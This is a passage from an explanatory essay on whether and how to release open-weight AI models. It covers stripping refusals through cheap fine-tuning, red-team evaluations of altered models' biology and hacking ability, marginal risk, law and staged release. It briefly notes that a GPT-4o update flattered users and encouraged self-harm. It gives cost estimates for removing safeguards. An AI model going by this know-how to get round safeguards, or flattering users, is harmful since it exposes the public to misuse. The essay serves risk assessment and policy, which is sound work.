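Some researchers would rather keep the knowledge in the model and control access to it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during training, then teaching the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. That could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers. With open weights, anyone who learned the marker could type it in, and fine-tuning could still unlock the knowledge because it remains in the model.

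Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique better suited to open release, in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters. The developer can delete those parameters from the version it publishes and keep the complete model for vetted researchers.

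## Deciding whether and how to release weights

Filtering can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights. The costs of removing and restoring safeguards matter here mainly because they rule out a common shortcut, which is to test the version that refuses and publish the model if it passes. A better procedure has six steps:

1. Alter the model as an attacker would, and test what it can do.
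2. Compare that with what the attacker could already get elsewhere.
3. Weigh any extra risk against the benefits of openness.
4. Check the law.
5. Choose a form of release.
6. Plan for problems that appear after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

### Testing an altered model

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, from August 2025, is the most detailed public example of the first step. Before deciding whether to release gpt-oss, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Most tests of tamper resistance assume a far weaker attacker, whose computing often costs under $2.

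The researchers altered several copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. They removed only the refusals from one copy. They trained others further, either in biology with a web browser or in hacking on 264 practice puzzles. Solving each puzzle requires defeating some form of security to find hidden text. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a dangerous level for fine-tuning to matter.

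They compared the altered copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above OpenAI's expert baseline of about 20 percent. Testing only the released version would have shown nothing about the model's knowledge.

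The other biology results were less alarming. The altered model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by very little. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

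Training gpt-oss in hacking achieved little. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was no safeguard to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon. The model would need an estimated 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably get caught.

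OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training tools. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

The researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. Other limits would have led them to understate it. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. (The filtering seems to have achieved little anyway, since gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biology-related data as the closed model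 o4-mini and did about as well on biology.) OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

A small developer can afford only part of this. Removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for testing should cost under $150 in computing, by the earlier estimate. Training the model to be better at something dangerous costs much more and requires specialist data. A developer without those resources could give an independent laboratory full access to the weights for an audit. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks such audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques available.

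### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. For any one dangerous ability, a rough measure is:

marginal ability = ability of the altered model − best ability the same attacker can already get

Most arguments about marginal risk are about what an attacker could use if the weights weren't released. An attacker could use a closed model, but its provider can watch for misuse and close the account. Another open-weight model is a much closer substitute. Evaluators need to alter it in the same way as the new model before comparing the two, or the new model will seem more dangerous than it is.

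A government assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice matters. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested K3's hacking ability in July 2026. The table combines the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The second column covers GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

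| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which asks for working exploits | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code on the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

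K3 could do nothing that the closed models couldn't, but it was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2. The comparison with GLM-5.2 seems more relevant to attackers who want to avoid supervision, because the institutes tested the closed models without safeguards that the public versions have. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, so attackers would have hardly anything to remove before using it for hacking.

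With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. At 10 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institutes also ran only some of their tests, and ran them before the planned release of the weights, so the results measure what K3 could do as supplied, not what further training might add.

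Marginal risk also has a weakness when many developers rely on it. Suppose each new model adds 5 points to the best open-weight score, and each developer decides that 5 points is acceptable. After eight releases, attackers have access to a model that scores 40 points higher, though no developer decided that a 40-point increase was acceptable. OpenAI's researchers give a similar warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could do this by setting a capability ceiling in advance and withholding the weights of any model above it, even if another open-weight model is just as capable.

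A release may only give attackers earlier access to capabilities they would soon get from another open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If an equally capable open-weight model is three months away, publishing now gives attackers access three months earlier. But a developer can easily be wrong about what others will publish, and the expectation becomes self-fulfilling if every developer releases early because it expects the others to.

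### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of openness can point to benefits that remain even if safeguards are removed. Most of the experiments on removing and restoring safeguards would have been impossible without open weights, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a near-frontier model. Open-weight models also compete on price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

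A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model without sending its records to anyone, and the supplier can't change or withdraw the model later. Toh and Jain, who want to restrict the most capable models, accept these benefits and add that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect.

Security teams have a particular need for privacy. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how they can use a local model to review code and sort vulnerability reports that can't easily leave their systems. But they then have to handle monitoring and access controls themselves.

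The first reason to restrict weights is that nobody can undo a release, which matters more as models improve. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the chairman of another House committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

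Misuse has already been reported. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But we can't tell from this how much the model contributed, or whether the attacker could have succeeded with something else.

The cost findings support different sides of this argument.

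| Finding | What it strengthens |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals is cheap | Restriction if the altered model is dangerous. If it is harmless, openness loses nothing, because refusals weren't what made it safe. |
| Restoring refusals is cheap | Openness, because businesses can fix accidental damage |
| Copying an altered model costs almost nothing | Restriction, because one person can supply everyone else |
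| Independent teams have broken most of the tamper-resistant safeguards they tested | Restriction, because developers can't promise that refusals will last |
| Undoing filtering takes more training, and data that may be expensive | Filtered release, mainly for biology |
| Customers can fine-tune away a closed model's safeguards for under a dollar | Openness, because closed models are less safe than they look, although their providers can still withdraw them |

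For the worst harms, these costs matter less than the size of the harm. Suppose a release would bring $100 million in benefits, and a particular kind of misuse would cause $10 billion in damage. The release breaks even if it raises the probability of that damage by:

$100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1 percentage point

Raising the cost of removal from $2 to $2,000 does not change this threshold. It helps only if it makes misuse less likely, and one well-funded person who shares the resulting model could cancel most of that gain. No current benchmark can measure the probability of misuse to within a percentage point, so developers have to rely on judgement and should say that they are doing so.

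### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on their models. A provider who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

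The rules for people who modify a model are much less demanding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning is exempt from a provider's duties because it uses less than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the underlying test is whether someone has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that regulators should judge this case by case. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

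A threshold low enough to cover safeguard removals that use little compute would also cover nearly all other fine-tuning. The 100-example run from the compute estimate used one 60-millionth of the model's pretraining compute. A threshold that low would also cover a shop that fine-tunes a model on 100 polite replies to customers, and anyone who uses 100 refusals to restore a safeguard. Some removal methods need no training, so no compute threshold could cover them. Even the longest attempt to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filtering used about 0.04 percent of the original compute, 800 times less than the current threshold.

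A test based on what the modified model does could in principle cover these cases, but regulators would still have to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous and outside the EU. The Act can do more through the duties it places on the original developer of a systemic-risk model, who is easier to identify and can still decide not to release the weights.

US federal policy has mostly favoured open models. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, as Toh and Jain recount. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. That conclusion predates the recent jump in models' hacking ability, so it only weakly supports either side today.

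The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight development. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report on each new model before deploying it. Publishing weights counts as deployment, but the law doesn't forbid it. The threshold is also useless against alterations that take little compute, because it is about 8 billion times the compute in the 100-example run. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge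 state AI laws, so developers should check what is still in force.

The House chairmen's report of November 2026 deals mainly with Chinese models. The committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a record of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

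The report warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". That estimate looks too high if the attacker only wants to remove refusals. The model appears to be GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters and would take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Three H100s could hold it with some memory left for training an adapter. Renting them would cost $216 a day, so $3,000 would cover about two weeks.

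An American open-weight model would have the same weakness. Choosing one might reduce the risk of hidden behaviour or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the model and removing its refusals.

### Choosing a form of release

Open and closed aren't the only options, and several developers have used something in between.

| Form of release | Who can alter the weights? | Main strength | Main weakness |
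|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Keeps all the benefits of openness | Nobody can reverse it |
| Filtered release | Anyone, but they have to supply the missing knowledge | Lasts longer than refusals | Poorly suited to hacking and other skills that overlap with ordinary work |
| Delayed or staged release | At first only the developer, later anyone | Gives testers and defenders time | The protection ends on a known date |
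| Access for vetted users | Approved users if they receive the weights, otherwise only the developer | Serves specialists | A leak turns it into an open release |
| Withholding | Only the developer | Prevents misuse of the weights unless someone steals them | Loses most of the benefits of openness |

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company waited two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

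Stronger refusals can't have justified much of that delay, since anyone could remove them after release. Giving partners time to find and fix flaws in their own software is a better reason to wait, but two weeks is short for that because large organisations can take months to install updates. AISI considers even the full 4 to 7 month gap between closed and open models a short window for defenders.

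A staged release can also give outsiders time to test a model. Moonshot offered K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which left Moonshot four days to reconsider. Moonshot went ahead with the release, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it used a custom licence. A licence may deter companies that fear a lawsuit, but it won't stop criminals. A staged release is useful only if the developer decides beforehand which results would make it stop.

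Giving vetted users the weights is much riskier than letting them use the model on the developer's servers. If 200 organisations hold the weights, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent. Hosted access avoids this problem and lets the developer cut off anyone who misuses the model, but users give up most of the privacy and local control that made open weights attractive.

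Toh and Jain propose three tiers of release: open weights for bounded educational models, open or gated access for research models, and hosted or structured access for the most capable models. A model's capability, autonomy, area of use and intended purpose may each indicate a different tier, and the model goes in the highest of these. Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body to decide.

This proposal is sensible in outline, but one detail would cause trouble. If someone shows that a model's safeguards can be removed, the body may provisionally move the model up a tier. That rule would cover nearly every open-weight model, including the harmless educational models that Toh and Jain want to keep open. The body would do better to assess what the model can do without its safeguards.

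### Three hypothetical models

Suppose evaluators alter three new models and run each one 100 times on a simulated network attack. The best existing open-weight model, altered in the same way, completes the attack in 10 of 100 runs. These numbers are invented, and a real release decision would also need tests in biology and other areas.

| | Model A: little dangerous ability | Model B: matches existing open models | Model C: adds a serious new ability |
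|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed after alteration | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Open release | Yes | Usually | No |
| Filtered release | Little to gain | Worth doing for biology | Only if the ability stays low after determined attempts to restore it |
| Delayed or staged release | Unnecessary | A short hosted trial | Yes, starting with hosted access and no fixed date for the weights |
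| Access for vetted users | Unnecessary | Only if the developer's ceiling is close | Yes, on the developer's servers |
| Withholding the weights | No | Only above the ceiling | Yes, for now |

Model A's developer should release the weights. Someone will probably strip the model's refusals within days, but the resulting model can't do much harm. The developer should still check how harmless fine-tuning changes the model, and publish a simple repair for businesses that want one.

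The decision about Model B is harder than it looks, because releasing it could add risk in two ways. It succeeded in 10 of 100 runs, so its true success rate could be between about 5 and 18 percent, and it might be somewhat more capable than the existing model. It could also be easier to run. If the existing model needs eight H100s, at $576 a day, and Model B runs on a good laptop, many more people can use the same ability. If Model B is neither more capable nor easier to run, and the absolute level of risk is tolerable, withholding it would deprive users of its benefits and do little to stop attackers.

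For Model C, the developer should withhold the weights and offer the model to vetted defenders through its own servers. Cheap realignment doesn't change this, because the people most likely to misuse the model won't realign it. Other developers may release a similar model within months, but defenders can use that time. If a similar model is released, the developer should run the comparison again and check the result against its ceiling, because a rival's release lowers Model C's marginal risk without making the ability less dangerous.

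### Planning for a release that nobody can undo

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn in the same way. A developer who publishes weights should assume that people will be able to keep using copies for as long as they want.

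Pre-release tests need a margin for error because people will later build better tools around the model and run it for longer. AISI has found that giving AI agents more compute during a test changes how capable they appear. A model that falls just below the developer's ceiling on test day will probably exceed it within a year, so the developer should treat it as already above the ceiling.

Some preparation is also worth doing before the weights go out:

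- Agree with hosting platforms on who can halt downloads, how quickly, and on what evidence. AISI expects a halt to slow the spread.
- Publish the test results for the altered model, so that defenders know what to expect from it.
- Record ways to recognise the model's weights. Someone determined can disguise a copy, but many people won't bother, and investigators can trace those copies after an attack.
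- Keep the original files available with a checksum, a short code that lets users confirm that a download is unaltered. A business that has damaged its copy by accident can then go back to the original.
- Name the people who will handle reports of misuse, and pay for their time beyond the first few weeks.

Governments and other institutions have to prepare as well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for combining openness with investment in monitoring and responding to misuse. For hacking, that mostly means fixing known flaws faster, which helps whether the attacker uses an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI at all.

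If serious problems appear, the developer can publish a safer replacement and try to make the old model obsolete, as AISI recommends. This could work quite well with ordinary users. Few people will replace a working model for safety alone, so they are more likely to switch if the replacement is also better or cheaper for the work they already do.
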